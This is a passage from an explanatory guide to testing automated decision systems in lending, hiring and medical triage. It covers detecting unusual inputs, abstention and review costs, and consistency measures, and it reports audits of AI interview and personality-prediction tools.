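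Neither approach helps with text in the record itself, such as the sentences Xu and colleagues added or anything an applicant writes in a résumé. The hiring tool cannot leave out the résumé and repeat the query. The operator can still make the question about such documents more precise. A tester can check whether this helps by running the same search twice, once with "Is Lena suitable?" and once with "Does the résumé show at least three years of paid bookkeeping?", and comparing the flip rates at the same query budget.

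## Finding unusual inputs and checking how the system responds

The tests described so far start with an ordinary case and edit it. But the system refused Rosa's loan application, which nobody had edited, because of a blank field. To find faults like this, testers look for *unusual inputs*, cases unlike most of those developers used to build or test the system. Researchers call these inputs *out-of-distribution*.

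### What counts as unusual

Before testing, the tester has to define "unusual" as conditions that a program or a person can check. The examples below come from an invented loan system.

| Kind of input | Example | How to recognize it | Response to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value out of range | An age of 190, or an income ten times the highest on record | Compare each value with the form's limits and with the training data | Report an error if the value is impossible; abstain if it is only extreme |
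| Missing or contradictory fields | No credit history; "unemployed" with a current employer | Count blanks and check the rules that connect fields | Ask for the correct value, or abstain |
| Rare combination of common values | A 22-year-old who owns a house without a mortgage | Count past cases with the same combination | Decide correctly, or abstain |
| Wrong language or format | A payslip in Polish, or a photograph taken sideways | Detect the language, file type and orientation | Decide correctly if the system supports it; otherwise report an error |
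| Group scarce in the training data | People who moved to the country last year | Count past cases for each group | Decide correctly |
| Case newer than the training data | A type of work contract that a recent law created | Compare dates and permitted values | Abstain until developers have checked such cases |

Unusual cases can be common even when unusual values are rare in each field. If ten independent fields each have an ordinary value for 90% of applicants, only 35% of applicants (0.9¹⁰) are ordinary in all ten. In the Actuaries Institute's *The Unfortunate Preponderance of Edge Cases*, Hugh Miller describes a 1950s study of 4,000 US Air Force pilots. It found that none had average measurements on every dimension, and designers began to make cockpits more adjustable.

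A case that is rare in the training data can also be common among the people the system will assess, because a lender's training data cover only past applicants. If a city bank opens a branch in a farming region, applicants who earn most of their income at harvest may make up 1 in 1,000 of its past loans and half of the new branch's customers. The tester should therefore count each kind of case both in the training data and among the people the system will assess. Errors can also affect the same people repeatedly, since a farmer whom the model misjudges this year will probably get the same wrong answer next year.

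*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unusual inputs that have a correct answer among the system's options from those that don't. A program that labels images as cats or dogs has a correct label for a cartoon of a cat, but not for an airplane. Similarly, a lending system should learn to handle a Polish payslip, but should refuse to score a request for a type of loan that the bank doesn't offer.

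### German answers in an English-language interview

One of the best-known tests with an unusual input required no technical skill. In *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), Schellmann and Wall tried two products that interview job applicants automatically, Curious Thing and MyInterview. They uploaded a fake job ad for an office administrator and researcher to both and selected the traits they wanted, such as attention to detail on MyInterview and humility and resilience on Curious Thing. Schellmann then applied for the job.

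Curious Thing interviewed her by phone. She first answered in English and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then retook the interview, answering every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9 for English. She repeated the German interview and got the same score.

MyInterview displays its questions on a screen and records the answers on video. Schellmann read out the same German article, and the tool returned a personality assessment and rated her a 73% match for the job. That put her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. The tool also produced a transcript for hiring managers, which turned the German into meaningless English that began, "So humidity is desk a beat-up. Sociology, does it iron?"

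Han Xu, Curious Thing's chief technology officer, replied that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result an "extremely valuable data point". Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had inferred personality traits from her voice, not from the content of her answers. Fred Oswald, a professor of industrial organizational psychology at Rice University, objected that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality and that employers can't use it for hiring.

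Curious Thing's score fell by 2.5 points, so the tool would have passed a directional test that checked only whether German answers lowered the English score. But an employer who sees 6 out of 9 will assume that the candidate speaks reasonable English. The tool should have reported that the answers were in another language. If Donnelly's explanation is correct, MyInterview's personality assessment would also ignore what candidates say in English. A tester could check this by having someone read an irrelevant English article in the same tone of voice.

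The test involved one speaker and one invented job. Schellmann said in Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI* that her tests weren't "exactly comprehensive or academic". They don't show how often either tool misjudged real candidates, and the products may have changed since. Still, a single interview was enough to show that each tool would score answers in the wrong language without rejecting them.

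### Cases written by experts

The easiest way to find unusual cases is to ask people who deal with them. Experienced loan officers or nurses can list the cases that confuse new colleagues and give the right response to each. They can also say which values are dangerous or impossible, even if no past case contains them.

*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. Such a model should raise an alarm when vital signs become highly abnormal. According to TechTarget, models trained only on patient data failed to recognize about 66% of injuries that could lead to death. They raised no alarm for very slow breathing or low blood sugar, and overestimated the risk from moderate injuries while underestimating the risk from severe ones. Testing the models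 on dangerous values that any doctor could list would have revealed the missing alarms, without any data on which patients died.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine for OpenAI's consumer health tool, and the researchers ran each case under 16 conditions. The most dangerous failures were at the two extremes of urgency. In 52% of emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within one or two days. Testing only textbook emergencies would not have revealed this fault. When friends or relatives played down the symptoms, the recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly toward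 less urgent care.

Other systems have done better on severe cases, but they still need to be tested on them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compares three chat models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses and 3 of 100 others, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and 6, and Grok 4.1 in 11 and 9. Part of the gap between the two groups exists because a model can't underestimate the urgency of a case that is already in the lowest category. Even so, reporting only the overall rates of 5% to 13% would leave out the higher rates of 8% to 22% among the patients for whom a delay matters most.

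Experts list cases that are unusual in their own work, so they may overlook inputs that are unusual for the software. A recruiter, for example, may have seen hundreds of odd career histories but never considered how software would handle an interview in German.

### Counting combinations of values

A program can find missing combinations more thoroughly than a person can. *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of possible combinations that appear in a dataset. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the formula

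CCᵗ(*D*) = |*D*ᵗ| / |*U*ᵗ|

where *U*ᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of *t* field values, and *D*ᵗ is the set of those that appear in the data *D*. Suppose a loan form records employment (salaried, self-employed, retired or student), housing (owner, renter or living with parents) and the number of applicants (one or two). This gives 4 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 26 pairs of values. If the training data contain 24 of them, coverage is about 92%. The two missing pairs, perhaps "student, owner" and "retired, living with parents", become test cases.

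A related measure compares training data with live data. It is the share of combinations in the live data that never occur in training:

SDCCᵗ = |*D*ᵗ(live) \ *D*ᵗ(training)| / |*D*ᵗ(live)|

A lender could calculate this every month. A rise from 1% to 6% would indicate that new kinds of customers are applying, before anyone knows whether they will repay.

A tester can cover every pair of field values with relatively few records. Each record on a 20-field form contains 190 pairs, so if each field has five possible values, a few dozen well-chosen records can include every pair.

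High coverage is weaker evidence for a trained model than for conventional software. There, a combination that triggers a fault usually does so every time, so a single test reveals it. A trained model depends on how often combinations appear in its training data, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one example may not be enough to influence it. Testers should also count how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study, Lanus and colleagues found that uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, so a low count doesn't prove there is a fault, but it is a reason to test the combination.

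Testing pairs of values misses faults that occur only when three or more values appear together. Testers also have to group numbers into bands before counting them, and the method doesn't apply directly to free text or images.

### Distance from the training data

For numbers such as income and rent, testers can measure how far a case lies from past cases. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes into account how much each field varies and how the fields are related:

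*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the average past case, and Σ contains the variances of the fields and the covariances between them. With two fields, the formula reduces to

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the case differs from the average in each field, and *ρ* is the correlation between the fields.

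In an invented set of past loans, monthly income averages $4,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, and rent averages $1,200 with a standard deviation of $300. Income and rent have a correlation of 0.8, because people with higher incomes usually pay more rent. Ana and Ben both earn $5,000.

| Applicant | Rent | *z*₁ (income) | *z*₂ (rent) | *D*² | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1,500 | 1 | 1 | (1 − 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 1.1 | 1.05 |
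| Ben | $900 | 1 | −1 | (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10 | 3.16 |

Each of Ben's values is as ordinary as Ana's, so a range check would not flag him. If the two fields follow a bell-shaped distribution, 57% of past applicants are at least as far from the average as Ana, but only 0.7% are as far as Ben. Ben may simply live in subsidized housing. His distance from the average shows that the model had few similar applicants to learn from, not whether it will judge him correctly.

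Distance is less reliable for images and documents. Researchers usually calculate it from a neural network's internal representation of the input, which contains only what the network learned for its original task. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance. This worked barely better than guessing, because the network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same weakness in these methods, which easily catch inputs far from the training data but mistake nearby ones for ordinary inputs. In a loan system, they would probably catch an applicant who enters yearly income in a field for monthly income, but might miss one who enters income after tax in a field for income before tax.

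Flagging inputs that a model classifies with low confidence misses many unusual ones. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with confidence thresholds that let 95% of ordinary images through. On average, the thresholds also let through more than 60% of the unusual images. The models gave high confidence to many unusual images and low confidence to ordinary ones that showed several objects.

Developers can add an "anything else" category and train the model on examples of it, but this helps only with inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network rejected bottles and cans but failed to reject hamsters and mice. A lender that trains its system to reject blank and unreadable payslips can't assume that it will reject a readable payslip belonging to somebody else.

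### Disagreement between equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about a particular person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They drew 101 random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each with the same method and gave all the models the same test cases. They call the probability that two of these models agree on a case its *self-consistency*. If *B*₀ of the *B* models answer no and *B*₁ answer yes, it equals

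SC = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

When all 101 models agree, SC is 1. A split of 90 to 11 gives 0.80, and a split of 51 to 50 gives 0.495, about the same as tossing a coin.

One dataset was COMPAS, which researchers use to predict whether people in the US criminal justice system will reoffend. Self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half the people in the test set and close to 0.5 for almost a quarter. For that quarter, the prediction depended essentially on which past cases were in the training sample. Average error rates differed little between racial groups, so a standard fairness check would not have revealed the problem.

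Cooper and colleagues then let the models vote and made the system abstain whenever self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 have to agree. On Old Adult, another common dataset, the error rate was close to 40% in the cases where the system abstained and 8% in those it decided, compared with 17% for a single model. Disagreement therefore identified many cases that the models were likely to get wrong. The same rule would make the system abstain on almost half the people in COMPAS, though. Averaging groups of models before the vote reduced the number of abstentions on Old Adult but raised the error rate on decided cases to 14%.

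Many cases that split the models are ordinary people close to the threshold. Models can also agree fully on an unusual case, because models with similar training may make the same mistake. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026) compares several models that warn of a patient's death. Different models missed different patients, so taking the highest of five predictions caught over 90% of those who died, but also produced about three false alerts for every correct one. Every model missed the same one patient, whose predicted risk never exceeded 18%, because the recorded laboratory values did not clearly reflect the decline.

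The method also requires the training data. A tester without it can compare products from several vendors, but disagreements between the products may reflect different definitions of the task as well as uncertainty about the person.

### Complaints and overrides

Complaints, appeals and cases where a reviewer overrode the system can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. The tester can read a sample, identify what was unusual about each input and build similar cases. For example, a complaint about a blank credit history could lead the tester to test every field that another organization fills in.

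These records leave out people who, like Milan, never learn that something went wrong. Applicants whom the system wrongly approves have no reason to complain, and reviewers can override only the errors they notice. The tester should therefore also examine a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

### Correct responses and how to score them

For each unusual case, the tester should write down the correct response before running the test. The system can decide the case correctly, abstain, or report an error to whoever supplied the input. It did none of these when it treated Rosa's blank field as a zero. Abstaining makes sense when a case is complete but hard to judge, because a person may be able to decide it. If the file is unreadable, the applicant needs an error message, because a reviewer can't read it either.

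| What the input allows | System decides | System abstains | System reports an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear decision | Pass if correct, fail if wrong | Safe, but costs a review | Fail, because it blocks a valid case |
| A decision only by a person | Fail, even if the guess turns out right | Pass | Partial pass, if the message leads to a review |
| No decision until someone corrects the input | Fail | Partial pass, because a reviewer has to ask for the correction | Pass |

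The test must include ordinary cases, or a system that always abstains would look excellent. The tester should also state how abstentions affect the accuracy figure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) excluded abstentions from accuracy, so on one set of conversations the figure covered 208 judgments for one version of Jev and 225 for another. A model can improve its score in such a comparison by abstaining on hard cases.

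Typed decision models need particular attention here because they can return only the options listed in the request. If "cannot tell" is not one of those options, the model must give an impossible case one of the ordinary answers.

Giving a system the option not to answer may not help much. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) told Jev to pass questions to a stronger model when unsure. It handed over 1.6% of 738 realistic tasks and only 3 of the 40 that it would otherwise have got wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev chose "not applicable" in 28 of 3,414 judgments. On one criterion, about recovering from errors in a conversation, it answered for eight conversations and was wrong every time.

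*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes training a model to use an abstention option. The option's wording was fixed within each source of training data, so the model may not recognize other wordings. A tester should try several, such as "none of these", "not enough information" and "send to a person".

A model that can abstain may still not do so often enough when questions become harder. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-14B on medical questions, giving it worked examples and an option to abstain. Altering the questions raised its abstention rate from 1% to 10% but lowered its accuracy from 62% to 46%, so the share of wrong answers rose by at least seven percentage points.

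### When the input contradicts itself

Contradictory records are difficult because a model can follow the wrong part with full confidence. Yang and colleagues gave Jev a log of people joining and leaving projects, and a summary that left out the last change. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the log's length and the number of changes.

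Jev's confidence was almost no help in detecting errors caused by the outdated summary. For these errors, its confidence was lower than for a correct answer in 53% of comparisons, which is close to chance. The figure was 83% when Jev made an error of its own on this task. A benefits file whose cover page is older than its latest entry could cause the same problem. One remedy is to have a model that reasons in writing check the summary first. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95% of outdated summaries when it reasoned, compared with 70% for Jev.

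Patients also contradict their records. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 40 such cases, such as a patient who denies drinking although blood tests point to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5, an older model, reversed 27% of its correct judgments when the contradiction appeared, while DeepSeek reversed 6%. A small model with extra medical training reversed 14 of its 28 correct judgments, a higher rate than the same model without that training. A hospital therefore can't assume that a specialized medical model will handle contradictions better than a general one.

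Shen and colleagues also warn that a model may seem stable because it extracts too little information to react to. A compressed model, Qwen-Int4, rarely changed its judgments but extracted little relevant information from noisy patient histories. They describe its judgments as "absent, not stable". That seems too strong, because on a separate task, identifying the most urgent problem, the model was right in 39 of 40 clean cases and reversed only one of those answers under stress. Its summaries would still be a poor basis for a doctor's decision, so a tester should score the extracted facts separately from the recommendation.

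### Selective prediction

*Selective prediction* means that a system decides some cases and abstains on the rest. Testers measure its *coverage*, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. Abstaining more often reduces coverage and usually reduces the error rate too.

Suppose an invented benefits system handles 10,000 cases, 500 of them unusual. It is right in 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones:

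- Errors on ordinary cases: 9,500 × 0.05 = 475
- Errors on unusual cases: 500 × 0.40 = 200
- Overall accuracy: (10,000 − 675) / 10,000 = 93.25%

The agency adds a detector that flags 80% of unusual cases and 5% of ordinary ones. It sends the 875 flagged cases, 400 unusual and 475 ordinary, to people. The system still decides the other 100 unusual cases, getting 40 wrong, and the other 9,025 ordinary ones, getting about 451 wrong. Its errors fall from 675 to about 491. Sending 875 randomly chosen cases to people would have removed only about 59 errors.

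Whether the agency should flag more cases depends on the cost of a review and the cost of an error. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a system should abstain. If a review costs *r*, a wrong decision costs *w* and reviewers never make mistakes, the system should abstain whenever the probability of an error is above *r*/*w*. If a review costs $20 and a wrong decision costs $400, the threshold is 5%. The table applies these costs to three versions of the detector.

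| Detector | Cases sent to people | Automated errors | Total cost if reviewers make no errors | Total cost if reviewers get 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 675 | $270,000 | $270,000 |
| Strict: flags 50% of unusual and 1% of ordinary cases | 345 | 570 | $235,000 | $241,900 |
| As above: 80% and 5% | 875 | 491 | $214,000 | $231,500 |
| Broad: 95% and 20% | 2,375 | 390 | $203,500 | $251,000 |

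The broad detector costs least if reviewers make no mistakes. If they get 5% of cases wrong, as the system does on ordinary cases, the middle version costs least, because with the broad one the agency pays for many reviews that improve nothing.

These figures are based on the assumption that errors are unrelated to flags within each group, so the system gets 40% of the missed unusual cases wrong. This may be optimistic, because the detector is most likely to miss cases that look ordinary, and the system may treat them as ordinary too. If the system gets all 100 missed cases wrong, automated errors rise from 491 to 551. The agency can check the assumption by having people review a random sample of unflagged cases.

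Many operators use the model's own probability as the detector and choose the lowest threshold that gives, say, 95% accuracy on past cases. Brom and Weigang found that this method did not reliably achieve the target accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, because a threshold can look good on one sample partly by luck. A stricter method called Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only if the sample provides strong statistical evidence for it, reliably met the target in all 190. But on newly collected items, even this method failed in two of six comparisons. Ordinary typing errors also invalidated an accuracy guarantee based on clean text.

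Such promises are especially hard to support for unusual cases. An operator needs a sample of at least 59 decisions, all correct, to be 95% confident that accuracy is above 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Few lenders will have 59 past applications with the same blank field as Rosa's and a known correct decision for each.

The same confidence threshold can also give very different results on different tasks. In *MMDM* (2026), when Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 97.6% of the time about how to search for information but only 50% of the time about emotions. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) compares Jev's results in Indonesian and in Indonesia's regional languages. Jev's average calibration was no worse in the regional languages, but its confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A threshold there would send people more correct answers to review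 for every error it caught.

A system can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. On Old Adult, the simple vote by Cooper and colleagues' models abstained more often for men than for women. The researchers argue that this can be better than giving one group more arbitrary and inaccurate decisions. The effect on people also depends on what happens after the system abstains. If an automatic approval takes a minute and a human review takes three weeks, the group with more abstentions waits longer for loans or benefits. The tester should therefore report waiting times for each group along with coverage and errors.

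## Measuring whether equivalent inputs get the same decision

Dana and Milan had the same finances but got different loan decisions because they worded their occupation differently. One such pair proves that a system can be inconsistent. To measure how often it is, a tester submits many pairs of equivalent inputs and records what differed within each pair, because each kind of difference points to a different fault.

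### Five comparisons

| What changes | What stays the same | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same input again) | Everything | Randomness in the model or the computers that run it |
| Wording | Facts, question and format | A reaction to style |
| File format, or the order of documents or options | The words | Bad text extraction, or a preference for a position |
| Other questions in the same request | The case and the question of interest | Interference between questions |
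| Version of the model or its software | The input | An unannounced change in how the system scores cases |

Testers should first resubmit the same inputs to get a baseline for how often the decision changes at random, because random changes also appear in the other four comparisons.

Chat models vary because they pick each word partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable word, but hosted models can still vary. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) suggests that providers may spread requests over machines that round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order. Delaunay ran seven open typed decision models on a single computer, and identical requests always returned identical probabilities.

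Measured consistency depends strongly on the number of repeats. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the probability that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ. Khatchadourian (2026) calculates in *Replayable Financial Agents* that this is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. A vendor that repeats each case three times will therefore report higher consistency than one that repeats it eight times, even if their systems are identical.

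Khatchadourian's study ran the same invented financial cases repeatedly, such as suspicious transactions that a software agent had to escalate, dismiss or investigate. Depending on the model and task, all runs agreed on 64% to 100% of cases. But when the software could not find a decision in the model's output, it recorded a default one, so repeated failures could count as agreement. A tester should record an unreadable answer as a separate outcome.

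Each version of a case also needs its own session. If the model can see its first answer, it may repeat that answer to stay consistent, or react to being shown the case again. *Same Facts, Different Updates*, a study of medical allocation, had models divide a scarce resource between two people, then showed them the scenario again with one added sentence. It compared the answers models gave with and without their earlier response in view.

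### Choosing a measure

The flip rate suits systems that output a decision. It depends heavily on how many cases are near the decision threshold, and it leaves out any change that doesn't cross the threshold. Three other measures cover what it misses.

| Measure | Formula | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | Mean of \|*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*)\| | One score per case, especially if several operators use different thresholds |
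| Total variation distance | ½ Σₖ \|*p*ₖ − *p*′ₖ\| | A probability for each of several options |
| Kendall's tau | (*C* − *D*) / (½*n*(*n* − 1)) | A ranking of *n* cases |

The average size of the score changes ignores direction, so the tester should also report the signed average, which counts increases as positive and decreases as negative. If half the scores rise by ten points and the other half fall by ten, the signed average is zero although every score moved.

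The half-sum that Delaunay uses alongside the flip rate is called *total variation distance*. It is most useful when there are more than two options. Suppose a triage system gives a patient probabilities of 0.60 for immediate care, 0.30 for urgent care and 0.10 for routine care. Rewording the input changes these to 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The decision and its probability stay the same, but the distance is 0.20 because a fifth of the total probability moved from urgent to routine. A nurse who looks at the second most likely option would now see routine care instead of urgent care.

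*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same cases. To calculate it, subtract the number of pairs that reverse their order from the number that keep it, then divide by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, and a complete reversal gives −1. Six candidates form 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbors gives (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. This formula assumes there are no ties, and statistical software normally uses an adjusted version when there are.

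### Stable scores and stable rankings

A system can keep the ranking while changing the scores, or barely change the scores while scrambling the ranking. Suppose a hiring tool scores four applicants and the employer's threshold is 0.60:

| Applicant | Original | New model version | Résumé converted to PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Jonas | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Kofi | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
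| Leah | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| **Average change in score** | | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| **Flip rate** | | 50% | 0% |
| **Kendall's tau** | | 1 | 0 |

A tester has to know how the employer uses the scores before choosing a measure. If the employer interviews everyone who passes the threshold, the new version is a serious problem because Kofi and Leah lose their interviews, while the PDF conversion does no harm. If the employer interviews only the top candidate, the new version makes no difference, but the conversion gives Ines's interview to Kofi.

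Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, call these two properties *rank-order stability* and *locational stability*. They measured rank-order stability with Spearman's correlation, which compares people's positions in two rankings and, like tau, equals 1 when the rankings match. Following a standard from psychological testing, they required a correlation of at least 0.90 for decisions about individuals and preferred 0.95. For locational stability, they tested whether scores typically rose or fell between the two conditions.

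### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea and colleagues developed these measures for an outside audit of two products that predicted job applicants' personalities from résumés and LinkedIn profiles. The auditors included Hilke Schellmann, who had also tested an interview tool by answering in German. The team tested assumptions the products relied on, such as that a recruiter could compare one candidate's résumé score with another's LinkedIn score. They did not test whether personality predicts job performance.

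The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical fields at New York University, of whom 89 supplied a résumé and 92 a LinkedIn address. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they submitted different versions of these materials to Crystal and Humantic AI through ordinary paid accounts, which cost about $3,000 in total. Both products scored dominance, influence, steadiness and a fourth trait, which Crystal called conscientiousness and Humantic AI called calculativeness. Humantic AI also scored five traits from a better-studied model of personality.

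| Comparison | Crystal: rank correlation by trait | Humantic AI: rank correlation by trait |
|---|---|---|
| Same résumé about a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Résumé in another file format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Résumé with and without a LinkedIn link | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | As low as 0.09 |

Both products would have done well on a test that only resubmitted the same résumé. Crystal reproduced its scores perfectly, but consistency fell below 0.90 for two of its four traits when the file format changed. The two products' file-format results are not directly comparable because the auditors compared PDF with plain text for Crystal and PDF with Word for Humantic AI, and plain text loses more of the layout.

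Crystal's results also show that an average can hide large changes in individual scores. The median steadiness score was 22 or 23 in every run, and the auditors found no general rise or fall. But two people's scores jumped from around 30 with plain text to around 60 with a PDF, and two others' scores moved the opposite way. Crystal's scores formed separate clusters, so a small difference in the extracted text could move a person from one cluster to another.

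Embedded links affected Humantic AI's results for a different reason. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, the product took information from that LinkedIn profile and stored a link between the profile and the email address in the résumé. When the auditors submitted a page containing only an email address from an earlier résumé, the product returned the same personality profile as before. In one case, it linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of the participant's referee.

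The connection worked in both directions. The auditors submitted a résumé with words such as "sneaky" and "adversarial", and this changed the score of the LinkedIn profile linked to it. This is a consistency fault, and it might also have let someone who knew an applicant's email address manipulate the applicant's score.

The memory could also distort the audit, because one submission could change the result of the next. The auditors therefore removed names, email addresses and links from later résumés. Anyone who tests a live product should check for such memory first, for example by submitting résumé A, then résumé B with the same email address, then A again.

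The auditors ran the résumés with and without links through Humantic AI about four months apart. Time probably explains little of the difference, since scores barely changed over one month, but the auditors could not fully separate its effect from that of the links. The participants were also unusually similar, and the auditors measured personality scores, not hiring decisions. The audit describes the products as they were in 2021.

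### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Also in 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio, a Munich company's tool that assessed applicants' personalities from video. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, an actress received a lower score for conscientiousness when she wore glasses and a much lower one for neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. Darkening a Black woman's video lowered her score for agreeableness and raised her score for neuroticism. Adding a bookshelf or a picture behind an Asian applicant made his score much higher for conscientiousness and lower for neuroticism. Changing the sound had little effect, although the tool supposedly assessed that too.

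Retorio replied that "just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account". The company thus accepted the measurements but disputed that the factors should be irrelevant. Human interviewers may well take them into account, but an interviewer who favors people with bookshelves is making a mistake, and software that does the same repeats the mistake for every employer that buys it. Agreeing on a list of irrelevant attributes before the test would probably have prevented this dispute.

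The journalists altered videos of a few people, so the test shows that such changes could move the scores, but not how often they did so for real applicants. Editing the background of an existing recording, rather than filming the applicant again, keeps speech and facial expressions exactly the same.

### Stability without validity

The main weakness of tests with real people is that nobody knows the right answer. Chen and Xiao avoided this by inventing 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. Each résumé had four rewrites that kept the same facts. One added redundant phrases, another turned bullet points into paragraphs, a third polished the text in the style of an AI assistant, and the fourth imitated damage from file conversion. The models scored each résumé separately, so the order of the candidates could not influence the result.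 Order did influence the result when Roy, Majumdar and Deb asked models to compare candidates directly.

The table compares several systems on validity (how often the stronger candidate scored higher), flip rate and the average of Kendall's tau across occupations.

| System | Validity | Flip rate | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 64.4% | 41.4% | 0.63 |
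| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% | 0.76 |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% | 0.99 |

Consistency is valuable only if the decisions are good. Someone who measured only stability would choose keyword matching, which hardly ever changed its ranking but put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time. A tool that gave every applicant a score of 70 would be even more stable, with a flip rate of zero, but its validity would also be zero. The two Llama models are almost equally stable, but their validity differs by 23 percentage points.

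Not all of the flips by Llama-3.1, the most valid model, were complete reversals. Chen and Xiao's formula compares whether candidate A is ahead, behind or level, so a lead that becomes a tie also counts as a flip. If every flip had been a complete reversal, Llama-3.1's tau would have been about 0.41 (1 − 2 × 0.296) instead of 0.76, so a large share of the flips were probably ties that appeared or disappeared. These still matter if the employer has to choose one person, but then the tie-breaking rule decides who gets the interview. In a fifth of the pairs, both candidates came from the same level, so either order could be defensible. Testers should report reversals, new ties and broken ties separately, and exclude the evenly matched pairs or count them on their own.

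Ties also explain how validity can fall far below 50%. Gemma's validity was 28.7% when it received plain text without the chat format it was trained on. Adding the chat format doubled validity to 57.6% but raised the flip rate from 36.3% to 45.6%. A model that gives many candidates the same score has fewer rankings that can flip, so it can look more stable while being less useful. Operators who adjust a prompt to reduce flips should check that they are not just producing more ties.

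The study used small models and synthetic candidates, and its exact rates are uncertain because it covered only 17 occupations. The finding that validity and stability do not always occur together does not depend on those rates, because the keyword method shows it so clearly.

### Questions in one request, and what confidence adds

Typed decision models accept several questions at once, which saves time and money. Delaunay sent 900 inputs to seven open models in two ways, once with each question on its own and once with a multiple-choice question and a yes/no question together. The inputs included short reasoning problems and invented emergency patients. For four of the models, at most 0.4% of answers changed. The other three were less reliable:

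| Model | Multiple-choice answers that changed | Yes/no answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nimble-9B | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Clef-27B | 0.8% | 13.7% |

To find the cause, Delaunay replaced the second question with an irrelevant one about whether the text was in English. Almost all the flips disappeared, so the models' answers had changed because the two questions were related, not because the request was longer. In a loan system, asking "Is the applicant's income stable?" might therefore affect the answer to "Should we approve the loan?" more than asking an unrelated question would.

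Changing the order of the questions did not solve the problem. In a smaller test, putting the yes/no question first cut the share of yes/no answers that changed from 13.1% to 0.9% for Clef-Flash-9B, but raised it from 4.9% to 10.9% for Nimble-9B. Sending important questions separately is the safest remedy, though it costs more. If the operator still wants to bundle them, the tester should use exactly the same bundle and order as the live system.

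One model, Laya-421M, was almost unaffected by bundling, evidently because the software split the bundle into separate questions before the model saw it. The model processed as many tokens for the bundle as for the separate requests combined. Its stability came from the software, so it might not hold in another program that runs the same model.

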